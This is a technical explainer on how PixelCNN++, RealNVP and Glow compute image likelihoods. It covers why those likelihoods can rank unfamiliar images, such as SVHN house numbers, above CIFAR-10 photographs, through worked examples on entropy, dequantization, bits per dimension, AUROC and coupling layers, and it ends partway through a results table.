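# Image likelihoods from PixelCNN++, Glow and RealNVP, and why they fail on unfamiliar data

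## Image likelihoods and the test for unfamiliar images

PixelCNN++, RealNVP and Glow are neural networks that learn a probability distribution from a collection of images. They can then assign any image of the right size a likelihood, a number that measures how probable the image is under that distribution. Researchers introduced the three networks between 2016 and 2018, chiefly as image generators, since sampling from the learned distribution produces new images. Other methods have since overtaken them as generators. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) credits much of the later gain in quality to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. The older networks remain useful for studying likelihood because they compute it exactly, so unexpected values cannot be due to approximation.

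One use of an image's likelihood is to warn that the image is unfamiliar. A classifier trained to tell cats from trucks will also give one of its labels to a picture of a house number, and a low likelihood should flag the picture before anyone relies on the label. From 2018 on, researchers found that unfamiliar images often get higher likelihoods than familiar ones, and they have disagreed about the reason ever since. The dispute involves a few ideas from probability and information theory.

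### Probability and density

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs that are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The number of possible images, 256 to the power 3,072, has about 7,400 digits.

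PixelCNN++ assigns a probability to each of these whole-number images, and the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. RealNVP and Glow treat pixel values as continuous. Any exact point in a continuous space has probability zero, so these networks give a density instead. In *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), Christopher Bishop gives the standard definition, in which the probability of landing in a tiny volume δx around the point x is p(x)δx. Density is therefore probability per unit of volume, and it has to be added up over a region to give a probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) warn that the density at a single image can't be interpreted as a probability, though they still call it a "likelihood", as does most of the field.

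A density can exceed one, and its value depends on the units. Dividing every pixel value by 256, so that intensities run from 0 to 1, shrinks each side of the space by a factor of 256. The density at every image then grows by a factor of 256 to the power 3,072, although no image has become more probable. Dividing by a constant preserves the ranking of images, but Bishop's textbook shows that a nonlinear change of variable can alter the ranking by moving the peak of the density to a different point.

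### What maximum likelihood training does

All three networks learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts their parameters to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images. The case for this objective comes from information theory, where an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average of that quantity over a distribution. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, the entropy falls to 2 bits, and a code that gives shorter labels to more common outcomes also needs 2 bits on average. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy.

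Now let p be the true distribution of the training images and q the distribution that the network has learned. A code built on q, applied to images that come from p, costs on average

−E_p[log₂ q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where E_p is the average over images from p and H(p) is their entropy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the number of bits wasted by coding with the wrong distribution. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when q equals p. Since H(p) does not depend on the network, raising the average log-likelihood is the same as lowering the KL divergence. Nobody knows p, so in practice the average runs over the training images.

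The average on the left is taken only over images from p, so training never scores the network on an unfamiliar image. It limits the likelihood of such images only indirectly, because the total probability must be one. The KL divergence is also asymmetric. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data from a mixture of several. The maximum likelihood fit avoided giving any data point a very small probability, and as a result it placed a good deal of probability where there were no data.

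### Dequantization

Continuous models such as RealNVP and Glow, when fitted to whole-number data, can place a very narrow spike of density at each whole number. The narrower the spike, the higher it can rise, so the likelihood can grow without limit, even on test images, while the network learns nothing about what pictures look like. Theis and colleagues explain that the continuous version of entropy is minus infinity for data on isolated points, so the average code length has no lower bound.

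The remedy is dequantization. Before each training step, the programmer adds to every pixel value a random amount between 0 and 1, so that an intensity of 17 becomes some number between 17 and 18. Each original image x now corresponds to a small cube of noisy images x + u. Adding up the model's density over the cube gives a proper probability for the original image, Q(x). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

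E_u[log q(x + u)] ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du = log Q(x)

Training maximizes the left side. The right side is the log-probability of a whole-number image, which cannot exceed zero. A spike in the density no longer helps, because most of the noisy copies land outside it, as the derivation in *Flow++* (2019) concludes. Uniform noise is still the usual choice for 8-bit images, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025).

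The noisy score is a lower bound on log Q(x), so it understates how well a continuous model would do on the original images. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that this puts continuous models at a disadvantage against autoregressive models, which fit the whole-number pixel values directly. The disadvantage matters when ranking Glow against PixelCNN++, but less so here because the usual comparison is between two sets of images under one network.

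### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ q(x) / D

where D is the number of values in the image. Lower means more likely. For a model of whole-number images, the figure is the average number of bits per value that an ideal lossless compressor built on the model would need. A model that treats all 256 intensities as equally likely, and every value as independent of the rest, scores exactly 8. A flow that works on intensities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 must add 8 bits per dimension to its raw figure, to undo the change of units described above.

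Dividing by D makes differences look small. Nalisnick and colleagues found a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between the CIFAR-10 and house-number test sets under one Glow network. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,302 bits per image. Many papers use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the gap is about 2,289 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 10 to the power 994.

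Theis and colleagues describe a model that produces white noise 99% of the time and a sample from an excellent image model the other 1%. The likelihood it assigns to any image is lower than the excellent model's by at most a factor of 100, or 4.61 nats. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which would hardly show in a table of results, yet nearly every sample from the mixture is noise. A model can therefore have a good average likelihood on test images and still place a great deal of probability on images that look nothing like photographs.

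### Bishop's rule

Bishop proposed using density as a safeguard in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Engineers in industry found it hard to show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error, and demonstrated a measure of this novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

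The general rule is to fit a density model to the classifier's training inputs, choose a threshold, and refuse to classify any new input whose density falls below it. The threshold might be the density that only one in a hundred held-out inputs from the same source falls below. The reasoning is that where the density is low, the classifier has seen too few examples to be trusted. The rule rejects inputs only for low density, never for high density. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier outlier detectors that put a threshold on density and knew of none that flagged unusually high densities.

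Bishop's rule could not be applied to photographs until density models could handle thousands of dimensions. Of the deep generative models that arrived in the 2010s, generative adversarial networks produce images without giving them a likelihood, and variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on it. The likelihood can be computed exactly with autoregressive models such as PixelCNN++, which predict each pixel from the pixels before it, and with normalizing flows such as RealNVP and Glow, which map an image reversibly to simple noise. Both kinds of model are also trained to maximize this likelihood, the same quantity that Bishop's rule uses. Nalisnick and colleagues began their 2018 study expecting a well-calibrated model to give its training data a higher density than some other dataset, and they cite a panel at a 2017 workshop on Bayesian inference where the idea had come up again.

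### Grading a detector

Researchers call images from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and images from any other source out-of-distribution, or OOD. A detector can wrongly reject an in-distribution image or wrongly accept an OOD one, and moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images that the detector correctly flags against the share of in-distribution images that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold.

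The area is the chance that the detector rates a random OOD image as less familiar than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Suppose three in-distribution images score 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 bits per dimension and two OOD images score 2.4 and 3.6, where a higher score means less familiar. The OOD image has the higher score in only two of the six possible pairs (3.6 against 3.2 and against 3.5), so the AUROC is 0.33. A random detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

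A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the images backwards more often than not. Reversing the rule would not fix this, because the backwards ranking does not always occur and a detector has to work on data that nobody has seen in advance. Nalisnick and colleagues found no such ranking when they trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10. Bishop's rule also differs from the best possible detector because it uses only the training density. The best detector scores an image by the ratio of its density under the OOD source to its density under the training source. The two give the same ranking if unfamiliar images are spread evenly over the whole space, but real photographs are not.

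### The datasets and the puzzle

The experiments use several public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 narrower classes, such as beavers and lawn-mowers. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains over 600,000 digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues took from street-level photographs in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people's faces, according to *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020). ImageNet is a large database of photographs of many kinds of objects, which researchers shrink to 32 × 32 pixels for these tests.

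Two further sets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, contain greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values each. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while FashionMNIST contains clothes, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) gave the set the same format as MNIST and the same number of images, 70,000, so that one could replace the other.

A Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, an example of likelihood inversion. Yet when researchers draw samples from the same network, no house numbers appear. Proposed explanations attribute the inversion to the data, the network architecture, the use of density as a measure of familiarity, or errors in the networks' density estimates.

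## How PixelCNN++ computes the probability of an image

PixelCNN++ computes the probability of a CIFAR-10 image by predicting each of its 3,072 colour values and multiplying the resulting probabilities. It goes through the pixels row by row from the top left, predicting each from the ones before it. The network therefore doesn't have to store a probability for every possible image, of which there are far too many.

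The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability. For an image with pixels x₁ to x_n,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the first pixel is black with probability 0.5, and the second is black with probability 0.9 whenever the first is. Both are then black with probability 0.45. The chain rule holds for every distribution, so the factorisation introduces no error of its own, and any error must come from the individual predictions. Each pixel splits further into its three colours. The network predicts red from the earlier pixels, green from the earlier pixels and red, and blue from all of these.

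Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the number of bits needed to encode an image is the sum of the bits needed for each of its values. This autoregressive method is still in use. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) uses the same pixel-by-pixel factorisation with transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

### Masked convolutions

One network makes all the predictions, using the same weights at every position. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced PixelRNN, which carries information across the image step by step through recurrent layers, and PixelCNN, which uses convolutions and is faster to train. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position.

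An ordinary 3 × 3 filter covers the current pixel and all eight neighbours, including four that come later in reading order. A network with such filters could copy the current pixel's value from its input instead of predicting it. PixelCNN therefore masks its filters by setting the weights for disallowed inputs to zero after every training update. In the first layer, the mask blocks later pixels and the colour value being predicted. Later layers may use the features at the current position, because those features were computed without the blocked values.

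Each further layer widens the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a prediction, but masked 3 × 3 filters leave a gap in it. Each layer can reach one column further to the right only by also moving up a row, so a pixel one row up and five columns to the right never affects the prediction, however many layers there are. In *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) found that this blind spot can cover a quarter of the potential receptive field. Their Gated PixelCNN removes it with two stacks of convolutions, one for all the rows above and one for the pixels to the left in the current row. The first stack feeds into the second, but the second doesn't feed into the first, because that would leak later pixels into the prediction. PixelCNN++ keeps this arrangement.

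### The discretized logistic mixture

The original PixelCNN ends in a 256-way softmax, which outputs a separate probability for each of the 256 intensities. It can represent any distribution, including one with several peaks. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) objected that this softmax uses a lot of memory and that the network has to learn from scratch that 128 lies next to 127 and 129. The softmax also learns to give zero probability to any intensity that never occurs in the training data.

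PixelCNN++ assumes instead that each colour value started as a continuous intensity, which the camera file then rounded to a whole number. The continuous intensity follows a mixture of logistic distributions. A logistic distribution is a bell-shaped curve with a centre μ and a scale s, which sets its width. The probability of falling below a point t is σ((t − μ)/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An intensity rounds to x if it lies between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, so

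P(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ [σ((x + 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ)]

The weights πᵢ add up to one. At each position the network computes the weights, centres and scales from the earlier pixels. A mixture is useful, for example, near the outline of an object, where the next pixel might belong to either the object or the background.

The two end values need separate treatment because a logistic curve extends below 0 and above 255. The lower limit is minus infinity for x = 0, and the upper limit is plus infinity for x = 255. All the probability outside the range therefore goes to the end values, and the 256 probabilities add up to one. With a single component centred on 255 and a scale of 2, the value 255 has probability 0.562 and the value 254 has 0.117. This suits CIFAR-10, where 255 is much more common than the values just below it.

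Salimans and colleagues found about five components were enough. Even with ten, the network outputs only 100 numbers per pixel, compared with 1,536 for the softmax version they built as a baseline. Other distributions also work. *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (Maat and Bloem, 2026) tested several on tables, music and images. The two best overall were one that predicts each binary digit of a number separately and one whose probabilities fall off exponentially on either side of a centre.

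### Why flat areas are cheap

Take a single logistic component centred on 100. If the true value is also 100, a scale of 2 gives it the probability σ(0.25) − σ(−0.25) = 0.124, which costs 3.0 bits. A scale of 0.5 gives σ(1) − σ(−1) = 0.462, or 1.1 bits. The narrower curve is much more expensive when the prediction is wrong:

| Scale | Cost if the true value is 100 | Cost if the true value is 110 |
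|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 bits | 8.2 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.1 bits | 27.6 bits |

The narrow curve saves 1.9 bits when the value is 100 and adds 19.4 bits when it is 110. If these were the only two possibilities, the narrow curve would use fewer bits on average only if more than about 91% of the values were 100. Maximum likelihood training therefore makes the scale small only where the earlier pixels reliably predict the next one.

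In flat areas, such as a patch of clear sky, the pixels above and to the left are a reliable guide because the next pixel usually has nearly the same colour. In fur or gravel, they predict the next pixel less accurately, so the network needs a wider curve. Suppose that every value in one image takes 3.0 bits, while in another image half the values lie in flat areas and take 1.1 bits each. The first image takes about 9,240 bits and the second about 6,330. The second is then more likely by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 876, although nothing in the calculation depends on what either image shows. An unfamiliar image with large flat areas can also take fewer bits, provided that the network's predictions stay as narrow and as accurate there.

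Van den Oord and colleagues had already noticed a related effect in the first PixelCNN study. Their networks needed 3.86 bits per dimension for ImageNet pictures at 32 × 32 pixels, but only 3.00 for CIFAR-10. They pointed to ImageNet's greater variety and its sharper pictures, in which neighbouring pixels are less alike and so harder to predict. The method used to shrink the CIFAR-10 photographs had probably left them blurrier, so even the choice of resizing software can affect an image's likelihood.

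### Predicting whole pixels

In the original PixelCNN, every layer keeps separate features for red, green and blue, so that the network can predict each colour from the ones before it. Salimans and colleagues thought this unnecessary, since the colours of a single pixel probably depend on one another in simple ways. PixelCNN++ computes one set of outputs from the earlier pixels and handles the colours with a short formula:

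P(r, g, b) = Σᵢ πᵢ · P(r | μ_r,i) · P(g | μ_g,i + αᵢ r) · P(b | μ_b,i + βᵢ r + γᵢ g)

Each P on the right is a single discretized logistic with its own scale. The observed red value shifts the centre of the green distribution, and the observed red and green values shift the centre of the blue distribution. The network also outputs the coefficients α, β and γ, so the strength of the dependence between channels can vary from pixel to pixel.

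The red, green and blue values share the weights πᵢ, so each component describes a complete colour, such as the blue of the sky or the brown of a branch. If the components were normal distributions instead of logistic ones, the formula would be equivalent to a discretized mixture of three-dimensional normal distributions with any correlation between the three values. Logistic and normal curves have similar shapes, so PixelCNN++ comes close to such a mixture.

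### Downsampling, short-cuts and dropout

Small filters capture relations between nearby pixels well, but they need many layers to connect distant parts of an image. PixelCNN++ therefore halves the width and height of its internal feature maps twice, and later enlarges them again. On the smaller maps, a filter spans more of the original image, and each halving leaves a quarter as many positions to compute per layer. Salimans and colleagues found that dilated convolution, which instead spreads a filter's weights further apart, performed equally well but required more computation.

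Shrinking loses fine detail, which the network needs to predict exact pixel values. Short-cut connections restore it by passing features from early layers to later layers that work at the same size. The CIFAR-10 network has six blocks of five layers, with short-cuts from the first block to the sixth, the second to the fifth and the third to the fourth.

The last change is dropout, which switches off a random half of certain features at each training step. This makes it harder for the network to memorise individual training images.

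### Parallel scoring and sequential sampling

To score an existing image, a program feeds all the image's pixels to the network at once. The masks ensure that the output at each position depends only on earlier pixels, so a single run gives the distributions for all 1,024 positions. The program then looks up the probability of each actual value and adds the logarithms. Training also runs in parallel because it needs the same calculation.

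Sampling a new image is slower because the network can't predict the second pixel until the program has drawn the first. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that includes PixelCNN++, the program starts by filling an empty image with random numbers. These don't affect the predictions because the masks hide every position not yet drawn. At each pixel, the program runs the whole network, picks one mixture component at random according to the weights, and draws red from that component. It then shifts the centre for green, draws green, and does the same for blue. The colour formula doesn't require running the network again, so a 32 × 32 image takes 1,024 runs, one per pixel.

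Storing intermediate results reduces the computation in each run, but Reed, van den Oord and colleagues point out in *Parallel Multiscale Autoregressive Density Estimation* that the pixels still have to be generated one after another. Their faster version treats the pixels within certain groups as independent of one another, given the pixels already generated, so it can generate a whole group at once. Slow sampling doesn't affect the detection of unfamiliar images, which requires only scoring.

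### Results on CIFAR-10

PixelCNN++ reached 2.92 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, the best result at the time. Salimans and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the network to see how much it mattered.

| Network | Bits per dimension on test images |
|---|---|
| PixelCNN | 3.14 |
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 |
| PixelRNN | 3.00 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 |
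| PixelCNN++ given the class of each image | 2.94 |
| PixelCNN++ with added noise instead of rounding | 3.11 |
| PixelCNN++ with a receptive field of 15 × 8 pixels | 3.03 to 3.07 |
| PixelCNN++ with a receptive field of 11 × 5 pixels | 3.07 to 3.11 |
| PixelCNN++ without dropout | above 6.0 at the end of training |

The network failed to train without short-cut connections. It learned more slowly with a softmax in place of the logistic mixture, and each pass through the data took longer, even though the softmax version is strictly more flexible. Salimans and colleagues could not say whether the original PixelCNN would also benefit from the logistic mixture, because it differs in other ways.

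The version with added noise uses uniform dequantization, so its score of 3.11 bits per dimension is only an upper bound on the true value. The gap between the bound and the true value may account for up to 0.19 bits per dimension of the apparent loss in performance. RealNVP scored 3.49 on the same images, and some of its distance from PixelCNN++ may also come from the noise.

Without dropout, the network reached less than 2.0 bits per dimension on its training images, while its test score rose above 6.0, not far below the 8 bits of guessing pixel values uniformly. Its samples also looked poor. An autoregressive network can give very different likelihoods to two sets of images from the same source because it has memorised one of them.

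The experiments with small receptive fields are the most relevant to what the likelihood measures. Van den Oord and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that a large receptive field was important, because their networks with larger fields scored better. Salimans and colleagues then limited each prediction to a block of pixels 11 wide and 5 high above the current one, plus 5 pixels to its left. With these 60 pixels, the network scored 3.11 bits per dimension, slightly better than the original PixelCNN. A network with a 15 × 8 field and extra layers scored 3.03, which matched the Gated PixelCNN and was only 0.11 worse than the full PixelCNN++, even though its samples had no coherent overall structure.

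Class labels have just as little effect. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32 × 32 image, so knowing the class can't save an ideal model more than that on average. When van den Oord and colleagues gave the Gated PixelCNN the class of each image, its likelihoods hardly changed, but its samples looked much better. The likelihoods of these networks depend mostly on relations between nearby pixels and very little on the kind of object in the picture.

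Later models have improved on 2.92. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) lists 2.80 for an autoregressive transformer from 2019 and 2.35 for its own diffusion model, which builds an image from coarse to fine.

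## How convolutional RealNVP and Glow compute the density of an image

While PixelCNN++ predicts an image value by value, RealNVP and Glow transform all the values together. They are normalizing flows, networks that turn an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, so running the network backwards recovers the image. Training pushes the numbers towards a standard normal distribution, in which each one varies independently around zero with a variance of one. The density of the list under this distribution is easy to compute, and multiplying it by the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks volume around the image gives the density of the image.

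### The change-of-variables formula

Consider first a single intensity x and a smooth, invertible function f that maps it to a number z = f(x), which researchers call a latent value. A narrow interval of width δx around x lands on an interval of width |f′(x)| δx around z. The two intervals contain the same outcomes, so they have the same probability:

p(x) δx = p_Z(f(x)) |f′(x)| δx

Here p_Z is the density of the latent values. Dividing both sides by δx gives the density at x. For example, if f doubles all distances near x, the density at x is twice the density at z, because the same probability fits into half the width.

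An image has D values, so the interval becomes a small box in D dimensions. The derivative becomes the Jacobian, a D × D matrix that records how much each output changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f multiplies the volume of the box. In logarithms,

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term on the right is the log-density of the latent values. For a standard normal distribution it equals −½‖z‖² − (D/2) ln 2π nats, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared latent values. It is therefore highest when they are all zero. The second term, the volume term, is positive where the network stretches space and negative where it shrinks it.

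Without the volume term, a network could raise its score on every image by shrinking them all towards zero. *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) explains that the volume term counteracts this. Shrinking each of 3,072 dimensions by a factor of 10 lowers the volume term by 3,072 × ln 10, or about 7,074 nats. Stretching everything doesn't work either, because the normal density falls quickly as the latent values move away from zero. The network scores best by stretching the space around the training images while keeping their latent values small.

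### A worked example for one pixel

Suppose that intensities run from 0 to 1 and that a layer of the flow predicts 0.60 for a pixel whose true intensity is 0.65. The layer subtracts the prediction and multiplies the difference, 0.05, by 20, which gives a latent value of 1. Multiplying by 20 adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats to the volume term. The log-density of the latent value under a standard normal is −½ · 1² − ½ ln 2π ≈ −1.4 nats, so the log-density of the pixel is about 1.6 nats.

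A normal distribution with its centre at 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gives exactly the same density. Multiplying by a large factor therefore amounts to a narrow prediction, like a small scale in PixelCNN++, and it is just as expensive when the prediction is wrong:

| Scaling factor | Log-density if the prediction misses by 0.05 | Log-density if it misses by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.58 nats | −5.92 nats |
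| 5 | 0.66 nats | 0.19 nats |

Small differences in the scaling factor add up over a whole image. Two images whose latent values are all 1 or −1 have equal latent densities. Suppose the network multiplies every value in the first image by 5. In the second, half the values are easier to predict, and the network multiplies those by 20 and the rest by 5. The volume term then makes the second image's log-density higher by 1,536 × ln 4 ≈ 2,129 nats. This is close to the 2,289-nat gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow.

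### From additive to affine coupling layers

To use the formula on whole images, a network has to be easy to invert and have a Jacobian whose determinant is quick to compute. Ordinary neural networks usually meet neither condition. The number of operations needed to compute a general determinant grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image would need about 29 billion operations, and training would repeat this for every image. The determinant of a triangular matrix, which has only zeros on one side of its diagonal, is much easier to compute because it is the product of the diagonal entries.

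The additive coupling layer in NICE has a triangular Jacobian. It splits its input into two parts, copies the first part, and shifts the second by an amount that a neural network m computes from the first:

y_a = x_a
y_b = x_b + m(x_a)

To invert the layer, the program computes the same shift from the copied part and subtracts it:

x_a = y_a
x_b = y_b − m(y_a)

The program never has to invert m, so m can be as complicated as its designer likes. Each layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two parts. It takes at least three layers for every value to be able to influence every other, and NICE has four.

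All the diagonal entries of the additive layer's Jacobian are 1, so the layer preserves volume. To allow volume changes, NICE adds a final step that multiplies each latent value by a learned factor. These factors are the same for every image, so the volume term is too, and the likelihoods of two images differ only because their latent densities differ. On CIFAR-10, NICE reached a log-likelihood of 5,371.78 nats for intensities between −1 and 1, which corresponds to about 4.48 bits per dimension.

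Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, added a scaling factor that depends on the image. The name stands for "real-valued non-volume preserving". The affine coupling layer computes

y_a = x_a
y_b = x_b ⊙ exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the networks s and t predict the scale and the shift. The exponential keeps every factor above zero, so the layer remains invertible:

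x_a = y_a
x_b = (y_b − t(y_a)) ⊙ exp(−s(y_a))

In the example above, s is ln 20 and t is −12, which turns 0.65 into 0.65 × 20 − 12 = 1.

With a semicolon between its two rows of blocks, the Jacobian is

∂y/∂x = [ I, 0 ; ∂y_b/∂x_a, diag(exp(s(x_a))) ]

The upper right block is zero because the copied part doesn't depend on x_b. The lower left block contains the derivatives of s and t, which may be very complicated, but it doesn't affect the determinant. The layer's volume term is the sum of the outputs of s. The determinants of stacked layers multiply, so their logarithms add, and the program adds up these sums as the image passes through the layers to get the volume term of the whole flow.

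### How RealNVP divides an image

RealNVP uses two kinds of mask to set which values a layer copies and which it changes. With the checkerboard mask, the layer copies the pixels on the black squares of a chessboard pattern and changes those on the white squares. Each changed pixel has copied pixels directly above, below, left and right, so s and t can use them all, whereas PixelCNN++ can use only neighbours that come earlier in reading order. The view that the architecture causes likelihood inversion depends largely on what coupling layers learn from neighbouring pixels.

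The channel mask copies half of the channels at every position and changes the other half. A colour photograph has only three channels, so RealNVP first applies a squeeze operation, which cuts the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and stacks the four pixels of each block along the channel dimension. A 32 × 32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16 × 16 grid with 12 channels. The squeeze only rearranges values, so it doesn't change volumes.

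Convolutional residual networks compute s and t. A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The CIFAR-10 version has eight blocks with 64 feature maps each. The model applies a hyperbolic tangent to the output of s, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then multiplies the result by a learned constant. This limits how much a single layer can stretch or shrink any value, though the shift t has no limit.

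Dinh and colleagues also apply batch normalization, both inside these networks and to the output of each coupling layer. It subtracts an average from each value and divides by a standard deviation, using statistics from small groups of training images. On the output of a coupling layer it is part of the flow, so this division adds −½ Σ log(σ² + ε) to the volume term, where σ stands for the standard deviations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dinh and colleagues average the statistics over recent groups to make training more stable when the groups are small. During testing the statistics are fixed, so they add the same amount to the volume term of every image.

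### The multi-scale design

To save time and memory, RealNVP sets half of the image's 3,072 values aside partway through and counts them as finished latent values. On CIFAR-10, the image first passes through three coupling layers with checkerboard masks, a squeeze, and three coupling layers with channel masks. The network then sets 1,536 values aside and sends the other 1,536 through four more checkerboard layers. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) uses a rebuilt version of this network as a baseline and reports that it has 10 coupling layers and 6.01 million parameters.

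The values that leave early have passed through fewer layers and describe local, fine-grained features. To see what the later values describe, Dinh and colleagues kept only those, replaced the rest with random numbers, and ran the network backwards. They used networks for larger pictures, including faces and bedrooms, and kept between 50% and 6.25% of the latent values. The latent values seemed to describe graphic properties of a picture more than high-level concepts, which they suspected was due to the heavy use of convolution.

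In another test, "Density estimation using Real NVP" generated images two and ten times as large as the training images. The networks extended the pictures across the larger area as a kind of texture. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere and has information about position only near the edges of the image, so the network treats most places alike. This fits with the PixelCNN++ experiments, in which a small neighbourhood of pixels was enough for a good likelihood but not for a coherent picture.

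RealNVP also transforms pixel intensities before the first coupling layer, because they have a limited range and a normal distribution covers all real numbers. It rescales each intensity to a fraction u between 0 and 1, then computes ln(u / (1 − u)), which can take any value. This function stretches very dark and very bright intensities more than medium ones, and the reported likelihoods account for this stretching.

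### Glow

*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) kept the affine coupling layer, the squeeze and the multi-scale design, and simplified much of the rest. It splits values only by channel, not in a checkerboard pattern. It repeats a single step of flow, which has three parts. In the table, h and w are the height and width of the feature grid, and c is the number of channels.

| Part of the step | Calculation | Contribution to the volume term | Same for every image? |
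|---|---|---|---|
| Actnorm | Multiply each channel by a factor s and add b | h · w · Σ log\|s\| | Yes |
| Invertible 1 × 1 convolution | Multiply the c values at each position by a matrix W | h · w · log\|det W\| | Yes |
| Affine coupling layer | Scale and shift half the channels by amounts predicted from the other half | Sum of the predicted log-scales | No |

Actnorm, short for activation normalization, replaces batch normalization. Large images use so much memory that Kingma and Dhariwal could process only one at a time on each processor, and the statistics of such small groups are very noisy. Actnorm initially sets s and b so that each channel has a mean of zero and a variance of one on the first group of training images. Training then adjusts them like any other weights. Nalisnick and colleagues left both kinds of normalization out of their Glow networks and found it sufficient to set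 the last layer of each coupling network to zero at the start of training.

The 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels so that the next coupling layer can change values that the last one copied. RealNVP uses a fixed pattern for this, equivalent to reversing the order of the channels. Reordering channels means multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones, which Glow replaces with a learned matrix W. W starts as a random rotation, which preserves volume. The same W acts at all h · w positions, so its log-determinant is added to the log-density h · w times. On a 16 × 16 grid, a determinant of 1.01 adds about 2.5 nats.

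Computing the determinant of W directly takes on the order of c³ operations. Kingma and Dhariwal also give a cheaper form, based on the LU decomposition from linear algebra:

W = P L (U + diag(s))

P is a fixed reordering, L is a lower triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal, and U is an upper triangular matrix with zeros on its diagonal. The log-determinant of W is then Σ log|s|, which takes on the order of c operations. Running time differed little in Glow's experiments because the networks had few channels.

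The CIFAR-10 network has three levels with 32 steps each. Every level begins with a squeeze, and the first two end by setting half of the values aside. The grid shrinks from 16 × 16 positions with 12 channels to 8 × 8 with 24 and then 4 × 4 with 48. In each coupling layer, a network with three convolutions and 512 hidden channels predicts the scale and shift. The weights of its last convolution start at zero, so every coupling layer initially leaves its input unchanged, which helps train such a deep stack.

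If Glow uses additive coupling instead, the volume terms of all three parts are the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues used this constant-volume version to study the role of the data.

### Likelihoods and samples

Glow scored better than RealNVP on all six datasets in Kingma and Dhariwal's comparison. Three of the datasets are categories of LSUN, a large collection of photographs of places. The table gives the results in bits per dimension.

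| Dataset | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.49 | 3.35 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 4.28 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.98 | 3.81 |
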